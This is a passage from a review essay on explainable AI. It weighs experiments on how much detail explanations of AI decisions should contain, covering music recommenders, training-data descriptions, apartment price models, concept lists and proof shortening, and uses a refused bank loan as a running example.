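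Lim and Oppenheimer then ran four studies with made-up events. In the first, 286 people read about events such as a university having a great year. The simple version gave one sign of this, such as the university entering a national top twenty, and the complex version gave three. People expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex after reading the complex version (5.59 versus 4.95 on a nine-point scale).

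In the second study, 201 people wrote their own explanations. They elaborated more on complex events than on simple ones, writing an average of 31 words against 26, but gave practically the same number of causes (1.29 and 1.26).

The third study is the most relevant because people rated explanations they had read. Lim and Oppenheimer showed 523 people explanations from the second study, which independent raters had scored for complexity from one to ten. With each extra point of the explanation's complexity, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points on a nine-point scale for complex events and by 0.24 points for simple ones.

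In Lim and Oppenheimer's third study, more complex explanations were more satisfying even for simple events, so the study does not support their conclusion that people favor simple explanations for such events. The results support the more modest claim that extra complexity helps less when the event is simple. Because the explanations all gave one or two causes, the study provides little evidence about whether people want more causes.

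The fourth study tested whether people expect a longer explanation simply because the description of an event is longer. All 253 participants read two details about each event. In some versions both details were good or both were bad, and in others one was good and one was bad. People expected the mixed events to need more complex explanations (5.67 versus 5.15). Length therefore can't be the only reason for the effect on expectations, though participants did not read or rate any explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer also tried to find out why people match the complexity of an explanation to that of the event, but reported that their results were uninterpretable.

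A refused loan could be a simple event or a mixed one, depending on how Dana sees it. The outcome is a plain "no", which might call for a short explanation. But if she has a good salary and expected approval, the refusal looks more like a mixed event, and a short explanation may satisfy her less.

### Noticing that something is missing

Gaps lowered the ratings of the Reddit explanations about as strongly as root causes raised them. But every explanation leaves something out, so what makes one seem incomplete? A reader told that leaves change color in autumn because their chlorophyll breaks down may still wonder what makes it break down.

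Korman and Khemlani proposed in *How people detect incomplete explanations* that an explanation seems complete when people can picture it as a single sequence of events. A chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, is easy to picture this way. If A and B each cause C separately, people have to keep two sequences in mind, so the explanation should seem less complete.

In the first experiment, 51 people played teachers marking students' explanations of invented things such as the "Zindo", a factory device. They rated each explanation from one (definitely incomplete) to five (definitely complete). Some explanations were chains with two links. For example, releasing a valve could make the Zindo engage a pump, and engaging the pump could make it narrow an aperture. These chains averaged 3.56, compared with 3.02 for explanations with two separate causes of one effect and 2.84 for those with one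 cause of two effects. A second experiment with 50 people gave the same order, with averages of 3.26, 2.83 and 2.64.

The first experiment also included explanations with a single link (for example, releasing the valve makes the Zindo narrow the aperture), which averaged 2.71. Adding a step in the middle therefore made an explanation seem clearly more complete, while adding a separate cause made no reliable difference. For the Reddit explanations, by contrast, root causes predicted ratings and the number of steps did not.

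The two studies asked different questions, and an explanation can seem complete without being good. People's prior knowledge may also matter. Most people can work out how an exemption from the one-child policy leads to more births, so they don't need the steps in between explained, but nobody can work out those steps for a Zindo. For most applicants, a bank's scoring program is probably more like the Zindo, so Dana might get more from a sentence on why three recent credit applications count against her than from another factor on the list.

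People also notice gaps in explanations they write themselves. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, repeated Rozenblit and Keil's procedure with 51 students and five devices, such as a zipper and a car's ignition. After the students tried to explain the devices, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 4.23 to 3.54. Ratings fell more when students felt they had left out big, important parts, and when their explanations contained fewer causal links. Feeling that they had left out small details did not predict the fall once the researchers controlled for the other measures.

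This is encouraging for key-factor explanations, because it suggests that people can do without the minor factors and still feel that they understand. But the students were judging their own explanations of familiar objects, and they had some idea of what a full explanation would include. Dana has never seen the bank's program, so she may not notice what a two-factor letter leaves out. She could tell that something was missing only if the letter gave the starting score, the cut-off and the size of the two deductions. She could then work out that those deductions alone would have left her with enough points for the loan.

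## A music recommender and a training-data description: does fuller detail improve understanding?

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested how much recommendation software should explain about how it works. The people given the fullest explanations understood the software best. The researchers had expected a medium amount of detail to work best, because they thought the fullest explanations would overload people.

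### Explaining why a program picked a song

The researchers built a program that recommended songs. Each participant named five artists, and the program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched that list. It picked 20 other artists whom those users often played, then chose songs by these artists using 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness, tempo and "danceability". The program combined the trees' votes on every song and put the eight songs with the most certain results on the playlist.

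Seventeen people took part, none with a background in computer science. They listened to their playlists with explanations on paper in front of them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had recommended it. Everyone had a sheet listing all the features the program could use. The other sheets differed between four groups.

| Group | People | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Confidence figure | Flow chart of the whole process |
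|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Middle | 5 | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Accurate but partial | 4 | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete but simplified | 4 | One-feature rule that imitates the 100 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Kulesza and colleagues reduced soundness by explaining a simpler model than the one that picked the songs, and reduced completeness by leaving information out.

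The full and accurate-but-partial groups got the same kind of song sheet, so the full group did not see more features behind each song. It did get ten additional similar listeners, a figure for the program's confidence, and a flow chart leading from the participant's list of artists to the final playlist. The nearest equivalent for Dana would be a page on how the program reaches a decision, with the starting score, the deductions and the cut-off.

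### Which information helped

The researchers scored each participant's mental model by counting the correct statements the person made during the session and on a final questionnaire, subtracting the incorrect ones, and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Naming a feature counted as correct if the program used it and incorrect if it didn't.

The full group had three of the four highest scores, though nobody scored above 8.4. Most of the middle group scored near the bottom. The accurate-but-partial group also had some of the worst mental models, even though its explanations were as sound as the full group's. The complete-but-simplified group had the second-highest average. Reducing completeness therefore seems to have harmed participants' mental models more than reducing soundness did.

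The researchers' counts of remarks about features show the same pattern. Participants in the two groups with the most complete explanations averaged 5.5 correct remarks and 4.6 incorrect ones, while the other participants averaged 4.3 correct and 6.3 incorrect.

Only some of the added information was useful. Participants rarely consulted the flow chart, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Showing more of the similar listeners also seemed to help people understand how the program chose artists. The confidence figure apparently did not improve their mental models, and only two participants mentioned it.

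People with the detailed song sheets expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person against 3.3). Kulesza and colleagues suspected that these sheets drew attention away from the other explanations, because people who had them looked at the flow chart 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the simplified group. But half of the people with the detailed sheets had no flow chart. If the average includes them, the full group, who did have one, looked at it about 1.6 times each, which doesn't suggest that they neglected it.

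Participants who received more complete explanations also found reading them more worth the effort. The researchers asked participants whether better recommendations would justify the time spent, and whether they would spend as long learning about other recommenders. They scored each group by taking these ratings and subtracting its ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The two groups with the most complete explanations scored highest, and the simplified group scored more than three times as high as the middle and accurate-but-partial groups.

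This evidence is weak because each group had only four or five people, so one unusually attentive person could change the order of the groups. The scoring also favored the groups with the flow chart, because it gave credit for describing the program's process, and two groups never received the sheet that explained that process.

An earlier experiment with a larger sample offers some support. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people a 15-minute tutorial on using an internet radio service. Half of them also got 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it decided that two artists were similar. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best change a station in a given way. Those who got the extra tutorial did better that day and five days later. This is a stronger test than counting statements, because people had to apply what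 they knew. However, they had learned it from a human tutor, and the other group got no explanation of how the service worked.

### When a simple explanation is false

The simplified group's sheets listed one feature as the reason for each song. For a song by Gotye, the sheet listed danceability and marked duration, energy, loudness and tempo as "not used for this prediction". But the 100 trees that actually produced the recommendation could use all of these features.

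Some participants noticed that something was wrong. One of them, whose sheets kept giving loudness as the reason, complained: "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that." The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations all came from this group of four. People also reported more mental demand when soundness was very low, according to Kulesza and colleagues. So a short explanation can still be hard work if readers have to puzzle over why it doesn't make sense.

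The simplified group also rated its explanations as incomplete, although they were among the most complete in the study. Across all participants, ratings of accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. People apparently don't judge the two separately, so a reader who notices a false statement may also suspect that something is missing.

Kulesza and colleagues compared the one-feature rule to commercial explanations, such as a film service that recommends a film because of its genre. The rule also resembles a key-factor explanation like the bank's two-factor letter, but the letter is sound as long as it says only that the missed payments and heavy repayments counted against Dana. It would become unsound if it added that the other ten inputs played no part. The low trust in the simplified group is a reason to avoid such a claim, but it is weaker evidence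 against leaving minor factors out.

People given a complete list may not realize it is complete. Every participant had the full list of features, yet each at some point assumed that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One had read the list several times and still asked whether the program considered the lyrics. An exhaustive explanation of Dana's refusal might therefore need to include an explicit statement that the program used only the twelve inputs.

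### Where staged disclosure came from

Kulesza and colleagues thought that abstract material such as the flow chart might work best on demand, after a concrete explanation of one song. This is a form of staged disclosure, which means showing a short explanation first and more detail on request. Designers had long used the idea for software controls. The Xerox Star, an early office computer, and early word processors hid advanced functions so that beginners would make fewer mistakes.

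Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed doing the same with explanations of AI systems. Their program, the E-meter, rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up weights for individual words. One version showed only a meter for the whole text. The other also colored each word to show how the program had interpreted it.

Seventy-four people used both versions. Beforehand, they expected the version with colored words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, exactly half chose each version for future use. Thirteen people said the coloring was distracting, but workload scores on the NASA questionnaire did not differ between the versions.

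Some people liked the plain meter because they misunderstood it. Nearly a quarter of those who chose it believed that it took the context of the whole text into account, but both versions used the same model, which looked only at separate words. The colored version made this visible, along with the program's mistakes. One user saw the program mark "isolated" as unimportant, though that word expressed the user's most negative thought. People can therefore prefer less detail because they don't know how crude a system is.

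Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students. Half of them saw the colored words only after they had finished writing and clicked a button labeled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted to see only the strongly emotional words. Others were puzzled that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of "I" to low mood. One student, who wanted to learn why the program worked as it did, asked if he or she could click the button again and was annoyed to hear that it would show nothing more.

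Springer and Whittaker responded with a design that would reveal more with each click. The first click would show one sentence on how the program calculated the rating, and the second would show the few words that mattered most. Later clicks would show the remaining words and details of the data and model. The researchers did not test whether this design helped anyone understand the program.

### A test with descriptions of training data

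Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, did test staged disclosure, in an experiment with 32 people who read descriptions of the data an AI system had learned from. Such a description covers, for example, who collected the data, what it contains and what it is meant for, but it doesn't explain any single decision. If the bank described its training data, Dana might learn that most of the past borrowers were much older than she is. That could help her criticize the program, but it wouldn't tell her why she lost 40 points.

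The researchers compared summaries with detailed descriptions, and descriptions shown all at once with descriptions shown in stages. Participants rated their trust in the system, its fairness, their own understanding and the mental load of the task. They also wrote critiques of the system, which the researchers used to measure understanding.

Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, proposes that detail shown all at once overloads readers and keeps them from using it, whereas showing the same detail in stages lets them absorb more of it at about the mental load of a summary. Anik calls this "cognitive scaffolding" and argues that it helps only when there is enough detail to need spreading out. According to the page, detailed descriptions shown in stages led to the best critiques, which the researchers had coded for accuracy, specificity, and whether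 they identified problems with the data.

The conference paper reports something quite different, as does a workshop paper about the same experiment (Anik and Bunt, 2026, in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*).

| Question | Project page | Conference and workshop papers |
|---|---|---|
| Did staging reduce the mental load of detailed descriptions? | Yes, to about the level of the summaries | Not reliably |
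| Which descriptions did people prefer? | Summaries | Detailed ones, despite the higher load |
| What did staging improve? | Critiques based on detailed descriptions | People's sense of having learned something |

The papers deserve more weight than a web page that advertises a project. The entry for Anik and Bunt on Anik's own list of publications also matches the papers, describing a preference for comprehensive information. If the papers are right, the experiment does not support the proposed mechanism, because the mechanism requires staging to lower the load and staging did not lower it.

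It isn't clear that readers were overloaded. Detailed descriptions produced a significantly higher load than summaries, but the average was only 3.5 on a seven-point scale. In the workshop paper, Anik and Bunt call this moderate and say they saw no clear sign of excessive load.

The evidence on understanding is weaker than the evidence on preference. Detailed descriptions made people feel that they understood the system better, but neither paper's summary of results includes an improvement in their critiques. Anik and Bunt also call the accuracy of critiques a limited measure of understanding, partly because participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. In an earlier study of 39 people, from 2024, they found that accuracy could depend on whether a description was written as a story or as questions and answers. Differences in critiques may therefore be due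 to the presentation as well as the amount of information.

Anik and Bunt worry that detailed descriptions produce the same illusion of explanatory depth that Rozenblit and Keil found with zippers and locks. They noticed participants skipping parts of the detailed descriptions, so a long description can apparently impress people who have read only some of it. Summaries, by contrast, sometimes left people doubtful.

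### Does overload reconcile the two studies?

In the music study, the full group did better than the middle group, which had less to read. If detail shown all at once overwhelmed readers, the full group should have done worse. But participants had up to two hours and could choose what to read and when, so the paper sheets may have worked like stages. The experiment can't show whether pacing mattered, because every group had this freedom and none had to take in everything at once.

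The two studies largely agree about preference but disagree about effort. In Anik and Bunt's 2026 study, people preferred detailed descriptions, but the detail increased their mental load. In Kulesza and colleagues' 2013 study, people with the most complete explanations were the most willing to spend time on them and felt they took the least effort.

The difference in tasks might explain this. Participants in the music study had to say after every song why the program had picked it, and they could find the answer in the flow chart when they would otherwise have struggled. A longer description of training data may have given readers more to read without making the critique easier to write. The results could also differ by chance, because the groups in 2013 were so small.

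The music study provides better evidence than the 2026 study that detail improves understanding. It found that people given fuller explanations said more true things about the program, while the 2026 results mainly show that people felt better informed. Neither study tested whether people could catch the systems' errors.

Designers who use staged disclosure must also decide what to show first. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) interviewed 8 focus groups and 12 individuals who were new to AI and had used explanations to work through tasks about an AI system. According to the 2024 preprint, the explanations had several levels of detail, with the more difficult material in levels two and three. Some participants said the information most important to them was in level three. Just knowing how much there was to read seemed to overwhelm people, and several relied on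 intuition instead of searching for the answer.

Dana could have the same trouble if the bank put its two main factors on the first page and the other ten behind a link. If she wanted to know whether her new job counted against her, the answer would be on the second page, which she might never open if the first looked like a full explanation. A lower average load among readers of a staged letter would be poor evidence that staging works, because it might only mean that most of them stopped at the first page. Researchers would also have to record how far people read and test what they learned.

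## Predicting apartment prices: fewer factors and catching errors

People can learn how a program works and still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

### Four ways to present a price model

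Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. One version of the model used only two inputs:

price = $350,000 × number of bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version used six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw how their version calculated the price, including the dollar value of each input. Others saw only which inputs it used and the price it predicted. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two versions predicted the same price, to the nearest $100,000, for all but one apartment.

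In the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided 1,250 people among these four combinations and a fifth group that had no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then went through twelve more. For each, those with a model guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves.

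The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model priced them far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that sold for $649,000, but the two-input version priced it at $1.19 million. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both versions priced it at about $1.5 million.

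The two-input version with visible workings is an exhaustive explanation of a simple model, not a key-factor explanation. The equivalent for Dana would be a bank that scored her on only two inputs, not a letter that left out ten. So these experiments give evidence about how much detail people can use, but not about what happens when an explanation omits real causes.

### Predicting, following and overruling the model

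The table shows the main results. The column on following the model compares people who could see how the two-input version worked with people who used the eight-input version and could not see how it worked.

| Experiment | People | Predicting the model's price | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting its price for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 1,250 | Best with two inputs and visible workings | No reliable difference | Worse with visible workings |
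| 2: Prices cut to a tenth | 750 | Best with two inputs and visible workings | No reliable difference | Worse with visible workings |
| 3: Own estimate first | 1,000 | Not tested | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| 4: Warnings about odd layouts | 800 | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with visible workings, unless people got a warning |

Seeing a simple formula improved neither of the last two outcomes. Together, these outcomes make up appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

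For the ordinary apartments, people who had a model estimated prices better than people who had none, but they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they changed its predictions just as much. The difference in confidence was not reliable in the second experiment.

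The third experiment used a finer measure called weight of advice, which divides how far people move from their first estimate by how far the model's price was from that estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1 million and settles on $900,000 scores 0.5. The simple visible formula again made no reliable difference to the scores.

The model was badly wrong about the two-bathroom apartment, and people with no model estimated its price better than people who had one. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings made the worst estimates for that apartment, and they also stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom one.

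On ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, people who saw how the model used all eight inputs were the worst at predicting its price, and their own estimates were the furthest from the model's price and the least accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They also note that the eight-input formula subtracted money for additional rooms, which may have looked like a mistake. Even so, these experiments are better evidence than the music study, which favored showing everything, because their groups were many times larger and people had to use what they had learned.

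### Why understanding the formula was not enough

The three tasks require different knowledge. Predicting the model's price takes only arithmetic. To decide whether to follow the model, people need to know how its accuracy compares with their own, and they can't learn this from the formula. To catch the error, they have to notice that three bathrooms are odd for one bedroom, but the two-input formula doesn't include the number of bedrooms. Someone could apply the formula correctly (3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000) and feel reassured by a price that is far too high.

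A bank employee checking Dana's refusal could make the same mistake. If the bank had wrongly recorded a payment as missed, the employee could use a list of deductions to confirm that the points added up to 580, but not that Dana had missed the payment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible workings made matters worse. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimates with their guess at the model's price still on the screen. Those who knew the two-input formula had guessed that price accurately, so the figure on their screen was much too high. Those who could not see the workings had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

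The other suggestion is that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and visible workings did no reliable harm. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's price, but the harm returned, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half of these participants also got a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and among those who got it, visible workings made no reliable difference.

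The researchers call this "information overload", which seems too strong a term for a formula with three numbers. The formula may instead have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from bedrooms. The warning mentioned bedrooms, so it would have helped under either explanation.

The experiments provide less evidence on whether fewer inputs help people catch errors. The number of inputs made no reliable difference to estimates for the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment, but it did in the second and third. The fourth used only the two-input version. All four experiments tested laypeople and used the same simple kind of model.

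Two recent studies address parts of the question without repeating the apartment experiments. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tests whether people choose to use a model to predict hourly demand for rental bikes, varying whether they can see how it works and how far they can adjust its predictions. The study is more about following a model than catching its errors.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies soundness instead. Participants learn to predict how a simulated AI sorts graphs into two classes. They see highlighting that overlaps by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent with the part of the graph that determines the AI's answer. The study mainly measures how well they predict the AI after the highlighting is removed. In the apartment experiments, success at predicting the model did not carry over to catching its errors.

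### How many visual concepts people can use

Explanations of image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, can be far longer than a list of eight inputs. Some name visual concepts that count for or against a category. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows one that explains the label "bedroom" with 37 concepts, including a bed (+4.2), a coffee table (−1.5) and sky (+1.3). Other methods drew on sets of 112 to 1,197 concepts.

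Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people could handle. They gave 125 participants ten images each. Three groups marked which concepts appeared in each image, choosing from a list of 8, 16 or 32. Their marks produced a score for each of four categories, and the category with the highest score counted as the prediction of the classifier's label. A fourth group saw ten example images for each category instead of concepts.

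| Explanation | Share of concepts in the image that people recognized | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | Not tested | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People shown 32 concepts instead of 8 took almost half a minute longer per image and did not make better predictions. Anyone who recognized the concepts perfectly would have scored 100 percent, because the researchers used only images for which the concepts pointed to the right label. This also means we can't tell from the study whether people would notice a wrong explanation. Results also varied widely within each group, so the small advantage over example images means little.

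Participants then chose how many concepts they would want, with a chart showing how many of the classifier's predictions each length of explanation accounted for. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33 percent), followed by 8 (28 percent) and 32 (21 percent). Only 6 percent wanted 64, which leaves about 12 percent for the shortest option, 4 concepts. Most people were therefore willing to read more to gain accuracy, but few wanted the longest explanation.

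Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, but add that developers looking for faults might accept longer lists than the laypeople in this study did. The evidence for this limit is mainly participants' preference, since nobody attempted the prediction task with more than 32 concepts and people did equally well with 8 and 32.

A longer list of concepts may not contain more causes. These methods look for correlations between labeled images and the classifier's output, and the results depend on which images the researchers use. The explanation for the label of an ice hockey arena listed a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with one set of images, but a plaything and a road with another.

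### Reading too much into a short explanation

If long explanations are hard to use, the obvious remedy is to leave things out, but readers may fill the gaps with guesses. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about models that used up to seven health measurements to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

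- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's result would change if two measurements changed
- a counterfactual, such as that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 30
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one could be judged true or false from the explanation, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". The bar chart, for instance, showed that BMI mattered but not in which direction, so participants could not infer from it that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk.

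| Explanation | Correct about what it stated | Correct about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39 percent figure, and their regression results imply the other three in that column. Random guessing would have given 33 percent. People most often read too much into the two explanations they understood best. They also rated those two as the easiest to understand, so the two would have scored higher on a preference measure, which would not have revealed the problem.

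Different explanations came with different statements, which could account for some of the gaps. However, the map and the counterfactual shared the same open statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven measurements for this person. About 24 percent rejected it after seeing the map, compared with 39 percent after the counterfactual. The bar chart result is harder to interpret because many people already believe that a high BMI is unhealthy, so they may have answered from general knowledge instead of misreading the chart.

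People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart or the model itself were also more confident than those who correctly said that they could not tell. The difference was not reliable for the other two explanations. Understanding an explanation did not keep people from reading too much into it. Participants who did better on questions about what the explanation stated did about as well as the others on questions it left open.

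An entirely true letter to Dana could cause the same problem. She would have got the loan if she had been in her job longer and had not recently applied for credit. If the bank told her only that, she might conclude that those two factors hurt her most, though the missed payments alone took almost twice as many points off her score. The two-factor letter might instead lead her to conclude that her new job made no difference.

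### Pairing explanations that correct each other

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing two explanations, each of which corrects the likely misreading of the other. They reject having the bank list everything its letter does not imply, because that list would have no natural end. They also doubt that people exploring a model freely would find the facts they need.

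Their example is a predicted risk of heart attack. One explanation shows that cholesterol contributed most, and a patient might infer that lowering it would be enough to change the prediction. The other shows that lower blood pressure and more exercise would together change the prediction, and a patient might infer that those two factors matter most. Together, the explanations show the patient what contributed most and which changes would be enough. Dana's letter could similarly name her two largest deductions and add that a job she had held longer and no recent applications would have been just enough to get her the loan.

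Xuan and colleagues say that the second explanation should add something new, can be broader or more specific than the first, should repeat little, and should share enough context for readers to connect the two. They express part of this as a formula:

information gain = information in the second explanation − information shared with the first

If the second explanation held 10 units of information and shared 2 with the first, the gain would be 8. If they shared nothing, the gain would be 10, but Xuan and colleagues advise against such pairs because readers could not connect them. The highest gain therefore doesn't identify the best pair. They also give no fixed way to count the units, which depend on factors such as an explanation's length, format and number of features.

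Their earlier study suggested pairing a counterfactual with a chart of overall importance, but their 2025 paper calls that pair incoherent because the chart describes the whole model and the counterfactual describes one person. It recommends replacing the chart with an explanation of what contributed to that person's result.

Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested the paired explanations on readers. They plan to compare the pairs with plain statements of each explanation's limits, and to measure trust and mental effort. The apartment experiments give them a reason to include some faulty predictions, since a second explanation could correct a misreading of the first but still distract people from an error in the prediction.

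## A maritime surveillance system: which reasons can be cut

The paired explanations add a second explanation to fill the gaps in a short one, but another approach is to start with a long explanation and work out which kinds of statement can be cut. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tried this with Consensus, a program that detects events such as illegal fishing. Consensus reaches its conclusions by logical proof, so it can print every step. Engineers can use the printout to find faults in the program, but the analysts who act on its warnings can't easily read it.

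### Three rules for shortening a proof

Blom and colleagues sort the contents of a proof into four kinds. Told knowledge is what people have reported to the system. Background knowledge is what the system already holds about its subject, such as the locations of ports. Inference rules connect premises to conclusions, and inferred knowledge is whatever the system concludes by applying them. Three rules then shorten the proof:

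- Flatten Logic removes steps that only restate a fact or join several facts with "and".
- Flatten Rules removes the inference rules.
- Filter Knowledge removes background knowledge and anything else the designers consider less relevant.

The table applies them to an invented proof that a trawler called the Heron was fishing illegally.

| Statement in the proof | Rule that removes it |
|---|---|
| A patrol plane reported the Heron in Gull Bay at 6 a.m. | None |
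| So the Heron was in Gull Bay at 6 a.m. | Flatten Logic |
| The plane's photographs showed the Heron's nets in the water. | None |
| So the Heron's nets were in the water. | Flatten Logic |
| Gull Bay is a body of water. | Filter Knowledge |
| Gull Bay is a marine reserve. | Filter Knowledge |
| So all of these are true: the Heron was in Gull Bay, its nets were in the water, and Gull Bay is a body of water and a marine reserve. | Flatten Logic |
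| A ship is fishing illegally if its nets are in a body of water that is a marine reserve. | Flatten Rules |
| So the Heron was fishing illegally. | None |

Flatten Logic cuts the proof from nine statements to six, Flatten Rules cuts it to five, and Filter Knowledge cuts it to three. Only Filter Knowledge removes root causes. The other two rules remove statements between the root causes and the conclusion.

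Blom and colleagues wanted readers to be able to reach the same conclusion from every version. The three-statement version of the Heron proof doesn't meet this goal. Readers learn that the Heron was seen from a plane in Gull Bay with its nets in the water, but those who don't know that the bay is a reserve can't tell what was illegal about that.

### What readers thought of the cuts

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 111, excluding those who gave nonsensical answers or worked too fast or too slowly. Each participant read six predictions about ships or the weather, each with a shorter and a longer explanation side by side. Participants rated both explanations from one to seven on whether they understood why the system had made the prediction, and on whether the explanation was sufficiently detailed,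 satisfying, complete and trustworthy. They also said whether the longer explanation contained helpful extra information.

The researchers made nine comparisons between versions, each using two scenarios. In five of the nine, the longer version got reliably higher ratings on all five questions. The paper reports this as 10 of 18 pairs because it counts the two scenarios separately, even though the researchers combined them before testing.

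Five of the nine comparisons isolate a single kind of information. The last column of the table shows the longer version's average advantage across the five questions.

| What the longer version added | What both versions left out | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements and joined facts | Nothing | 0.07 points |
| Background knowledge | Restatements and joined facts | 0.18 points |
| Background knowledge | Restatements, joined facts and inference rules | 0.69 points |
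| Inference rules | Restatements and joined facts | 0.69 points |
| Inference rules | Restatements, joined facts and background knowledge | 1.25 points |

The amount of text does not explain these differences. In one scenario from the first row, which predicted a blizzard in Alaska, the full proof took about 300 words, most of them repetition, and the version without restatements took about 60. Across the two scenarios in that row, 65 percent of participants said the longer version contained no further helpful information. In one scenario from the last row, which predicted cyclone damage, the longer version added only a 12-word footnote saying that a category 2 cyclone is likely to cause moderate damage to homes.

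### Keeping the steps that connect the facts

The inference rules appeared as footnotes, and most participants who commented on them found them helpful. Blom and colleagues attributed this to coherence, meaning how well the causes in an explanation link together. One reader called a prediction of fog "disjointed" without the rule that fog tends to form in light winds and moist air after a clear night. In the Heron proof, the rule about marine reserves shows why the plane's two observations matter, though it adds no new information about the ship.

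Rules can also correct a wrong guess about what a term means. Consensus counts a ship as engaging in "illegal fishing activities" if it transfers fish to another ship without permission, or carries turtles it has no license to catch. In the same study, one of five participants with a defence background pointed out that the definition "needn't involve any actual fish" and was not at all obvious.

On ten of the 18 pages, only one version of the explanation included the inference rules. On seven of those ten, the version without the rules also lacked the closing sentence that stated the conclusion. This may have made it seem disjointed, even though the prediction appeared at the top of the page. The reader who complained about the fog explanation also mentioned that the other version "includes the prediction of fog". But the missing sentence can't be the only reason people preferred to have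 the rules, because both versions kept the conclusion in the two scenarios behind the last row of the table, which has the largest advantage.

People trained in logic also prefer proofs that leave out easy steps. In 2022, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, in *In the Head of the Beholder*, gave 16 students proofs of odd medical conclusions, such as that amputating a finger is also amputating the whole hand. The students rated proofs as easier when the researchers omitted or merged simple steps. The experiment did not objectively test whether students understood the shorter proofs better. Alrabbaa and colleagues also warn against cutting too much. If a proof lists only its premises and each one looks reasonable, readers may not be able to find the combination that leads to the odd conclusion.

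### Background knowledge that readers don't have

Adding background knowledge to explanations made little difference in one comparison and a clear difference in another. The difference may have been small in the first because the added facts were obvious. In one of its scenarios, the longer explanation of a heatwave added that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25 degrees. In the other, about locating a woman on a yacht, the longer explanation added, among other things, that the woman was alive and that the Celtic Sea was not a living thing. About 75 percent of participants said the longer explanations in this comparison contained no additional helpful information.

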